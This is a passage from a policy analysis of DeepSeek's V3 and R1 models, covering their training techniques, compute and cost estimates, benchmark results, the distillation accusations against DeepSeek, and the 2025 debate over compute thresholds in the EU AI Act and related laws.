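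The saving depends on spreading tokens evenly across the experts. Early in training, a router may send more tokens to a few of them. Those experts then learn faster and receive still more tokens, while the others learn little and most of the model's parameters are wasted. The chips that hold the overused experts also take longer to finish, which leaves the other chips idle.

Developers usually spread work evenly across a model's experts by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training minimises, but a strong penalty makes the model somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek relied mainly on giving each expert an adjustable bonus, which counts towards its score when the layer selects experts but not when the layer weights their outputs. After each training step, the software lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty,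 to prevent extreme imbalances within a single text. Load balancing doesn't itself reduce the number of operations, but without it the model would have gained much less from having so many experts.

Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, trace V3's design through Google's GShard of 2020, the French company Mistral's Mixtral model and a paper that DeepSeek published in January 2024. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogues the methods used to train V3 and Llama 3, and credits DeepSeek with 5 of the 17 innovations listed for V3. Barnett adds that developers are more likely to cite their own work, so that share may be too high. Other companies could have adopted most of the same methods, and a regulator following the research literature could have anticipated them.

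### More capability from each token

DeepSeek added a single-layer module that predicts the token after the next one, so the model learns from two predictions at each position in the text. Lockwood notes in *DeepSeek R1* that this takes more computation per training step but needs fewer steps to reach the same quality.

Multi-token prediction slightly raises the number of operations per token because it adds an extra module. The estimate from active parameters leaves this module out, but one layer on top of 61 probably adds only a few per cent. In DeepSeek's trials on smaller models, training with the module improved results on most benchmarks. DeepSeek could have used this gain to reach the same quality with less text, which would have lowered the FLOP count, or to get a better model from the same text, an improvement that would not be reflected in a legal threshold based on operation counts.

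After training, V3 can run without the module or use it to draft a token ahead and then check the draft. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of the drafts are correct and that this makes the model produce text 1.8 times as fast.

Better training text would also have raised capability without adding operations, but DeepSeek disclosed little about its data. Epoch AI considers it plausible that the company used better text than the Llama models were trained on. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell how much of V3's efficiency came from the published techniques and how much from the training text.

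### Less time and money for the same operations

DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic made training cheaper without reducing the number of operations. Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take up half as much memory, and the H800 can multiply them up to twice as fast. But an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 different values. If a group of numbers includes a very large one, a scale wide enough to fit it rounds many of the small ones to zero, and these errors can spoil the training.

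DeepSeek dealt with this by giving a separate scale to each group of 128 values passing through the model and each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an extreme value affected only its own group or block. It regularly moved the running sums into a more precise format and kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision throughout. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25 per cent compared with 16-bit training. The method cut training time by less than half because part of the work stayed at higher precision and converting between formats took time.

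Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation whether they are 8-bit or 16-bit. If DeepSeek had trained the same model entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have taken longer and cost more, but it would have been just as far from the EU threshold.

The other large saving was in communication between chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* explains that these models are hard to train quickly because their experts are spread over many chips. Tokens have to travel between the chips, and each token requires too little calculation to keep the chips busy in the meantime.

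Epoch AI roughly estimates how long communication between machines could delay training. For each token, V3 sends a list of 7,168 numbers to eight experts in each of 58 layers, which comes to about 10^20 bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. Sending all of it over the network would take more than eleven days. This counts only the data sent to the experts while the model makes its predictions. The outputs also have to be sent back, and both transfers happen again when the model learns from its errors. Without countermeasures, communication alone could have taken longer than the actual 54-day run.

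DeepSeek reduced the delay in two ways. It overlapped batches of work, so that the chips calculated on one batch while the data for another was travelling. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. A token crossed the slow network once for each machine, then used faster links to reach the chips inside. The engineers set aside up to 20 of each chip's processing units to manage this traffic.

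All this raised utilisation without changing the number of calculations. If the chips had been idle for 50% longer, DeepSeek's costs would have risen, but its FLOP total would still have been 3.3 × 10^24. Many improvements in the field are of this kind. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, 9 took negligible compute to develop, typically because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a full model.

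Using 8-bit arithmetic and better communication between chips lowers the cost of a training run without changing its number of operations. These techniques would have moved a model further from the reach of SB 1047, which set a minimum training cost, but they make no difference to whether the same run meets the EU's presumption, which is based on operations. Like cheaper chips, they do let a developer with a fixed budget perform more operations and so come closer to the EU threshold.

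### Less memory in use

V3's compressed attention, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention, mainly helps after training, when people use the model. To produce each new token, a language model refers back to all the earlier ones. To save time, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values, instead of recalculating them. In a long conversation, these lists take up a lot of memory. V3 stores one shorter list per token, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values.

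Zhao and colleagues report that V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. But V3 does more arithmetic when it generates text. According to Epoch AI, V3's attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model when a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

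The memory saving makes a model cheaper to offer to many users, and so may affect how widely it spreads, but training compute does not reflect this saving. DeepSeek's experiments with V2 suggested that compressed attention also produced a better model than the usual ways of saving memory. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust those results.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes V3 as extremely good for its compute compared with its peers, and raises the question of which innovation deserves most of the credit. DeepSeek's published tests can't fully show how much each technique contributed, because training the full model repeatedly with and without each one was too expensive. The engineers instead tested the techniques on smaller models, then combined them in a single large run.

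### Compute outside the reported run

Some of V3's ability came from another model, through a form of distillation. During post-training, DeepSeek trained V3 on worked solutions that an internal R1-series model had produced for problems in mathematics, programming and logic. R1 is DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers. The company released a version of it in January 2025.

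DeepSeek measured the effect on an older model, V2.5. Adding solutions from R1 raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 31.1 to 37.4. V3 probably improved in the same subjects, but it may have gained less because V2.5 was weaker and had more room to improve.

The 2.788 million chip-hours do not include the training of this internal model, and DeepSeek did not say how much compute that training took. The released R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, gives an idea of the scale. Epoch AI estimates that the main phase of R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a second phase might have doubled that. The estimate depends on a guess about how many questions the model attempted at each step, and could easily be double the true figure.

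If the internal model took a similar amount of compute on top of the same base, including it would bring V3's total to between 3.9 and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With or without that compute, V3 would probably have stayed below half of the EU threshold. A developer that distilled from a much larger model would leave far more compute out of its reported total, and laws differ on whether such compute counts.

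### Benchmark results

DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 405B. The scores below are percentages, except for Codeforces scores, which are percentiles among human competitors.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
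| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 | 25.3 |
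| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |

V3 led by a wide margin in mathematics and competitive programming, the subjects in which it had learned from R1. It beat GPT-4o on every test in the table except SimpleQA. Claude was clearly better at graduate-level science and repairing software, and slightly better on MMLU-Pro. The differences on MMLU are too small to mean much. Overall, the scores put V3 level with two of the best ordinary chat models of 2024.

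DeepSeek ran these tests itself and chose which to report. Epoch AI says that, in general, such scores tend to favour the developer that publishes them. The comparison also left out o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which was already available and much stronger at mathematics and science. V3 was therefore close to the leading models but did not match the best of them.

The results are directly relevant to the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. They are much less relevant to the dangers named in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047. None of the tests examined whether V3 could help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack by itself or evade human control. GPQA includes difficult biology and chemistry questions, but choosing the right answer from four options is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work.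 SWE-bench measures whether a model can change existing software, a skill useful to attackers as well as programmers, but not whether it can find and exploit a security flaw.

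## Whether the reported cost and efficiency were out of line

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. The figure drew little notice in December 2024 but became famous a month later, when R1 came out and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. Many people took the $5.6 million as the price of building a leading AI model, and so as a sign that DeepSeek had defied everything known about AI costs. Whether it had depends on what the figure covers and how fast training costs were already falling.

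### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the total training cost at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main run accounts for $5.328 million, training on longer documents for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000.

DeepSeek probably did not pay that rent. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. At $1 per GPU-hour the same run would have cost $2.8 million, and at $4 about $11 million, with no change in training compute.

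The assumed price was not especially low either. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, which they considered optimistic, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $2.3 million, less than half of what DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap because training it took few operations. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs, and thought the chip time was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

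DeepSeek said the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, since it counts only chip time. These omissions are large. Patel and colleagues say compressed attention, just one of V3's techniques, took a team several months to develop.

### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The Hopper family also includes the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion and operating them $944 million, and they were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on the chips themselves.

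If the chip count is right, V3's training run used very little of DeepSeek's capacity. The H800s and H100s together could have supplied the run's 2.788 million chip-hours in six days. DeepSeek therefore had room for many experiments whose cost is not included in the $5.6 million, though nobody outside the company knows how many it ran.

The estimates have several weak points. Patel and colleagues present the chip count as a belief and refer readers to one of their firm's products for the details. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded and funded it, and the two companies use them for trading and serving customers as well as for training. No one can therefore say how much of the $1.6 billion to attribute to DeepSeek, let alone to V3. The $944 million has no stated period, so it could cover one year or several.

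The H100s are the most doubtful part. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei points out that American rules had barred the sale of H100s to China since the chips were released, so DeepSeek could only have obtained them through smugglers. He also notes that Nvidia called DeepSeek's work fully compliant with the export rules.

Other published totals do little to confirm the estimate. Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, valued 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, but he took the chip count from press reports and cited SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips. In interviews he had wrongly called them 50,000 H100s, which he corrected in the essay. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gives $1.3 billion for the servers and cites the same SemiAnalysis report. The totals, which range from $500 million to $1.6 billion, are therefore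 largely one firm's estimate, counted and retold in different ways.

### One training run against a company's whole budget

The $5.6 million looked very low next to the billions that American AI companies were spending because those billions also paid for research, staff, failed attempts and chips that would be used for many models. Amodei rejected the comparison, writing that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models V3 came close to, for "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much to train as V3.

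Some of the press then made the opposite mistake. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* compared DeepSeek's spending on servers with the cost of one training run, as if the first figure disproved the second. DeepSeek had never claimed that $5.6 million was its total spending, and it could reuse the servers for its next model.

The same confusion returned in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplement and a longer version of the paper both give the costs. R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took 41,000, and preparing the examples for fine-tuning took 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000.

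Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) gave this figure as the cost of training R1 and contrasted it with the much higher figures reported for American rivals. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. Including the base model brings the cost of chip time to about $5.9 million, which still excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model.

The published hours also contradict two earlier guesses. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek did not disclose R1's compute because the amount would have shown that it had more chips than it had admitted. If the company's figures are accurate, the final runs needed only 512 chips for less than two weeks, so disclosing them would not have shown this. Epoch AI had guessed $1 million for this stage, and 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its first phase alone. At the average speed of V3's main run, 147,000 chip-hours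 would yield only about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the internal reasoning model that helped to train V3 took a similar amount, counting it would raise V3's total to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the range implied by Epoch AI's estimate.

Of the laws discussed so far, only SB 1047 would have included a cost condition, and its $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not the cost of a company's servers. V3's training would have met that threshold only if the average cloud price had been at least about $36 per chip-hour.

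### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei argued that V3's training run wasn't a breakthrough, though it cost a fraction of Sonnet's. He had reasons to want this to be true. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and his essay's stated purpose was to defend American export controls on chips, which V3's success seemed to undermine. He did credit DeepSeek, calling V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting, and he accepted the reported training cost.

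His argument has four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year.
2. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should therefore have cost a third or a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3.
3. V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that it performed like a model trained with half the resources.
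4. Fourfold times twofold is eightfold, so it would have been "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier.

Amodei concluded that V3 at best matched the existing trend and probably fell short of it. A Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings, which was the one thing he considered new and geopolitically significant. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he predicted that several companies would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply.

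The fourfold rate is his guess. A 2020 paper by his team had suggested that better algorithms brought a gain of about 1.68 times a year, and he believed progress had since become much faster. His rate also measures cost in money, so it includes cheaper hardware and better use of the chips. Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 2.7 times a year counts only computing operations and should be lower for that reason alone.

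By Amodei's numbers, V3 was on trend if the comparable American models had cost eight times $5.6 million, or about $45 million. But the eightfold saving assumes a gap of a full year, and elsewhere in the essay he describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Doubling this for V3's weaker performance gives an expected saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times, so V3 would be on trend if Sonnet had cost $25 million to $35 million. Amodei put Sonnet's cost at "a few $10M's", which could be above or below that range, and declined to give the exact number. His argument is strong against the idea that DeepSeek had made training hundreds of times cheaper, but it doesn't establish whether V3 was slightly ahead of the trend or slightly behind.

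The comparison also depends heavily on the factor of two. Amodei thought it was generous to DeepSeek, citing Anthropic's internal tests and Sonnet's lead in real-world coding. DeepSeek's published scores are more favorable to V3, which beat GPT-4o on nearly every test and Sonnet on several. If V3 was as good as those models, the trend predicts only a two- to fourfold saving, and V3 probably saved more.

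Two outside assessments, both informed judgements rather than measurements, came closer to Amodei's view. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year. They were not surprised that a model released in December could match GPT-4o, released in May, with less compute. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

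### The trend in operations

Compute thresholds count operations, so comparing training compute is a better test for them than comparing costs. GPT-4 was the strongest model available when OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI never disclosed its training compute, but outsiders usually estimate it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-sixth as much.

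Under the erosion formula, the expected fall over 21 months, or 1.75 years, is g^1.75, where g is the yearly gain in efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Expected fall in compute over 21 months |
|---|---|
| 1.8 (low end of Ho and colleagues' interval) | 2.8 times |
| 2.7 (their central estimate) | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 6.8 times |
| 4 | 11 times |
| 6.3 (high end of their interval) | 25 times |

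The sixfold fall works out to an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, almost exactly the central estimate that Ho and colleagues published before V3 existed. Anyone who applied their rate to GPT-4 in 2023 would have expected a model of the same quality to need about as much compute by the end of 2024 as V3 used.

However, V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true gain was more than sixfold. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks, and V3 came close to Sonnet. If OpenAI's 2023 methods would have needed k times GPT-4's compute to match V3, the full gain in efficiency is 6k. If k is 2, the gain is twelvefold, or slightly more than fourfold a year. V3 would fall outside Ho and colleagues' interval only if k were greater than about 4. Nobody can measure k directly, because that would mean training a larger GPT-4 with old methods, so V3 may still have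 been moderately ahead of the trend.

Post-training, which Ho and colleagues' rate leaves out, may account for part of any such lead.

V3 looked far more exceptional next to Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released that model five months earlier and gave its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between eleven and twelve times V3's. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it improves by a factor of only 1.6 in five months. For ordinary progress to explain V3's advantage over Llama, the field's efficiency would have had to improve about 350-fold a year.

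Llama was a poor yardstick because it is a dense model. Nearly all of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, and developers had been using such designs for years. Meta chose a design that is simpler to train but takes more computation. Comparing V3 with Llama therefore makes it look as if DeepSeek achieved these savings in the last five months of 2024, when they had been available for much longer. Epoch AI similarly explains that the smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and did significantly worse mainly because it lacked many of V3's design features.

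The comparison with Llama is still useful to lawmakers, though, because a threshold applies to the models companies actually train, including those with wasteful designs. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the gap between Llama and V3 equals more than two years of progress, even though their developers were working in the same year. An average trend, even one that V3 fits, doesn't show how widely developers vary around it.

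### The charge that V3 learned from American models

DeepSeek's critics offered another explanation for V3's efficiency, distillation from American models. If they are right, some of the compute behind V3's abilities was used in other companies' training runs, and the sixfold fall overstates what DeepSeek's own methods achieved. V3 would still be a capable model below the EU threshold, but a developer with no stronger model to learn from could not reach the same level with so little compute.

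Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts media reports from January 2025 suggesting that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from those models, but didn't say how they knew. Amodei took no position. The charge was mainly about R1, but it also affects V3 because DeepSeek used an R1-series model in V3's post-training.

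DeepSeek's researchers denied to *Nature*'s referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the longer version of their paper, they say that they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly, but say they did not intentionally include such material in the last phase of the main run. Their account does not cover the examples used in V3's post-training, and outsiders cannot check it because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

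The results for R1-Zero give the denial some support. Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for correct final answers and gave it no worked solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, the harder of the two mathematics tests in DeepSeek's comparison, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A model can evidently develop strong reasoning without another company's solutions at that stage. But the researchers also say that the base model's training text already contained a great deal of reasoning, which helped the model propose plausible solutions, and some of that text may have come from OpenAI's models.

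The American companies made more detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to train R1's successor and had found new ways to hide it, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had traced the exchanges through internet addresses, technical data about the requests and information from other companies. DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1 per cent, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*.

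Even 150,000 exchanges could be useful in post-training, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples. But these accusations come from competitors, who made them more than a year after V3's release, and OpenAI's accusation is about DeepSeek's next generation of models. The accusations make it more believable that DeepSeek would train on rivals' outputs, but they don't establish that it did so for V3. DeepSeek itself acknowledges that V3's training text included answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted on the web.

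## The dispute over thresholds in 2025

Policymakers hardly reacted when DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. The reaction came after 20 January 2025, when the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. According to *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025), R1 was the first model to publicly match OpenAI's reasoning model o1, ahead of anything from Anthropic, Google or Meta. DeepSeek's chat app became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. The host of a podcast by Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, reported that people in the industry were calling this AI's "Sputnik moment" and that President Trump had called it a wake-up call.

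DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump was inaugurated and revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation, made for reasons unrelated to the argument about thresholds, removed the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations just as that argument began. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so the critics' most important remaining target was the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

At the end of January, Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, predicted that some people would use DeepSeek as a "rationale for eliminating domestic oversight". Over the rest of the year, criticism of compute thresholds came mostly from academics, think tanks and campaigners who wanted better oversight rather than none. They made four claims that are easy to confuse: that a leading model now fell below the threshold, that any fixed threshold becomes outdated, that reasoning models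 gain abilities that total training compute hardly reflects, and that compute no longer determines capability.

### Chip controls and compute thresholds

Much of the early argument was about American limits on chip sales to China rather than thresholds. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replied that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development and that American companies make them all the time. Ball also thought that R1 did not invalidate the controls.

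Lennart Heim, Koessler's co-author on the 2024 defence of thresholds, wrote a commentary with Huang that ChinaTalk republished in late January. They thought it was too early to judge the chip controls, because these only became meaningful in October 2023 and DeepSeek's H800s were made to get around the earlier version. They expected the controls to have less effect on any single training run than on a country's whole AI industry, because AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to serve users.

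Export controls limit how much compute a country's companies can get, whereas a compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties. The controls can succeed even if one Chinese company trains an excellent model on 2,048 chips, as long as China has less compute overall than it would have had without them. But that model is a problem for a compute threshold whether or not the controls work. If Brookings is right, the controls lead developers to use compute more efficiently and so stay below thresholds, while if RAND is right, developers everywhere are becoming more efficient, which makes thresholds less effective everywhere.

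*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) helps explain why people mixed up the two debates. It argues that the EU threshold and the chip controls both rest on the belief that ever larger training runs are the main source of AI progress, and that recent events have undermined this belief.

### A leading model below the threshold

In May, Dinah van der Geest (2025) argued in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, that R1 undermined the idea that "thresholds based on FLOPs can reliably indicate an AI system's potential impact". Van der Geest, who works for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, warned that highly capable models could now escape scrutiny by falling below a threshold.

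V3's results support her main point. It scored about as well as two of the best chat models of 2024, and it was trained with a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins. Some of her other evidence is weaker. She compares DeepSeek's training compute with that of a GPT-4 model, but OpenAI has never disclosed that model's figure. She also describes Biden's order as if it were still in force, though Trump had revoked it four months earlier.

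Much of her article is about a different problem, the Dutch tax agency's use of a simple risk-profiling algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm wrongly flagged many minority and low-income families, with terrible consequences. No compute threshold, however low, would sensibly cover such a program. The case is a good reason to regulate how governments use algorithms, which the AI Act does through separate rules for high-risk uses, but DeepSeek did not make that reason any stronger.

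Van der Geest doesn't propose abolishing compute thresholds either. She recommends using FLOP "as one input among many", together with capability tests and assessments of real effects. The EU's criteria for designating a model below the threshold already work roughly like this, but the Commission has to decide to use them.

V3 is mainly a problem for thresholds meant to identify the most advanced models. How serious a problem it is for the EU's threshold depends on what "most advanced" means in the Act. Hacker and Holweg set out two readings in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, published online in December 2025. On a dynamic reading, only the top few models at any moment count, so a model leaves the category when better ones appear, even though it is no less risky than before. On a static reading, the standard is roughly the level of the best models in August 2024, when the Act entered into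 force, and it rises only slowly if at all. They prefer the static reading, partly because a fixed number of operations makes little sense if the standard keeps moving.

On the static reading, there is a strong case that V3 has high-impact capabilities, because it roughly matched the best chat models available in August 2024, and it would keep that status. The 10^25 presumption would then miss a model that the Act's definition covers. On the dynamic reading, V3 might have qualified for a few months at most.

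Hacker and Holweg are often close to the critics but reach a milder conclusion. They write that progress in distillation and reinforcement learning "may soon make high FLOP thresholds obsolete", and cite DeepSeek to show this. They would still keep the thresholds, because every alternative they consider is also crude and companies need a clear number. They argue that the law should handle exceptions separately, for instance by treating a model distilled from one above the threshold as if it had the same capabilities.

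That exception would not clearly have covered V3. The only teacher DeepSeek has acknowledged is its own internal reasoning model, which was probably also below 10^25 FLOP. V3 would fall under the exception if DeepSeek had deliberately copied a larger American model, but that is exactly what DeepSeek denies and outsiders cannot check. Designation on the basis of measured capabilities avoids this difficulty. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, considered it an open question whether the extra duties would apply to R1, and expected this to be one of the AI Office's first important decisions about interpreting the Act. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.)

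V3 is weaker evidence that thresholds had missed a dangerous model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They also warn that anyone can remove a public model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. But they rate R1's own safety as moderate, comparable with GPT-4o's, and their comparison measures how a model responds to requests for harmful content, which doesn't establish whether R1 could give real help with a weapon of mass destruction. DeepSeek had shown that a model close to the leading ones could fall below the threshold. If leading models later acquired dangerous abilities, a model like V3 could presumably acquire them too.

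### The decay of a fixed number

Heim's main reply to the excitement was that nobody should have been surprised. His Just Security article, *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, says that better algorithms alone halve training costs about every eight months. It estimates that, at current cloud prices, the final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost about $3 million by early 2025.

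This is a good reply to anyone who thought DeepSeek had made a unique breakthrough, and it agrees with the comparison of V3 and GPT-4 by operation count. But it weakens the case for a fixed threshold, because legislators could have treated a single outlier as an exception and left the number alone. V3 was roughly on trend, so they should expect many more developers to reach the same level with even less compute.

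In November 2025, the think tank CERRE argued that FLOP thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't favour or single out a particular technique. It also argued that the thresholds could quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because training runs keep growing. The Commission had only a handful of companies in mind, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, with the number rising faster each year.

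Both kinds of decay can happen to the same law. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in 2024 will take only about 8 × 10^22 by the end of 2028, though this calculation extends an uncertain trend for more than four years. The threshold would then miss new models that use less than a hundredth of its compute to do what a model at the threshold could do in 2024. It would also cover 165 models, according to a median forecast, many of them far behind the leading models. Changing the threshold to correct either error would make the other worse.

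Van der Geest proposes comparing each new model with the best-performing models at the time, much as Hooker suggested in 2024. Hacker and Holweg's objection to the dynamic reading of the Act applies to both proposals.

A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and said the threshold should change over time. By April 2026, however, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

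Van der Geest also worries that developers will deliberately build models that stay just below a threshold. V3 is poor evidence for this. The EU's duties did not yet apply when DeepSeek trained it, and a company with few chips has good reason to limit the compute it uses regardless of the law. V3 was also so far below 10^25 FLOP that DeepSeek is very unlikely to have been trying to avoid the threshold.

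### Reasoning and compute at the time of use

R1 raises a problem that V3 does not. DeepSeek took a finished base model and made it much better at reasoning with a small amount of further training. For R1-Zero, the earlier version that learned by reinforcement alone, Guo and colleagues describe each training step as follows:

1. The software selects 32 questions, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
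2. The model writes 16 solutions to each, 512 in total.
3. Simple rules check the final answers and the format, and give each solution a score.
4. The software compares each score with the average for the same question, then adjusts the model so that better-than-average solutions become more likely.

Over 10,400 steps, the model learned to write longer solutions without being told to, because longer reasoning led to more correct answers. R1 went through a similar process, with extra rounds of fine-tuning to make its reasoning readable and improve its performance on ordinary tasks. Its scores can be compared with V3's on the same tests, and are again percentages, except for Codeforces, where they are percentiles.

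| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 51.6 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The gains are very large where a program can check the answer and modest elsewhere. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. The table may understate the effect in mathematics and programming, since V3 had already learned from an R1-series model.

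How much compute this took was unclear at first. Epoch AI made the early estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP from the number of training steps, the solutions per step and their average length:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 solutions × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The 8 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. Generating a token takes about four, twice the usual number, because V3's attention takes a lot of compute at this length. Training on it takes another four. The result is a little under a fifth of V3's training compute. Even with a second phase of the same size, V3 and R1 together would stay below half the EU threshold.

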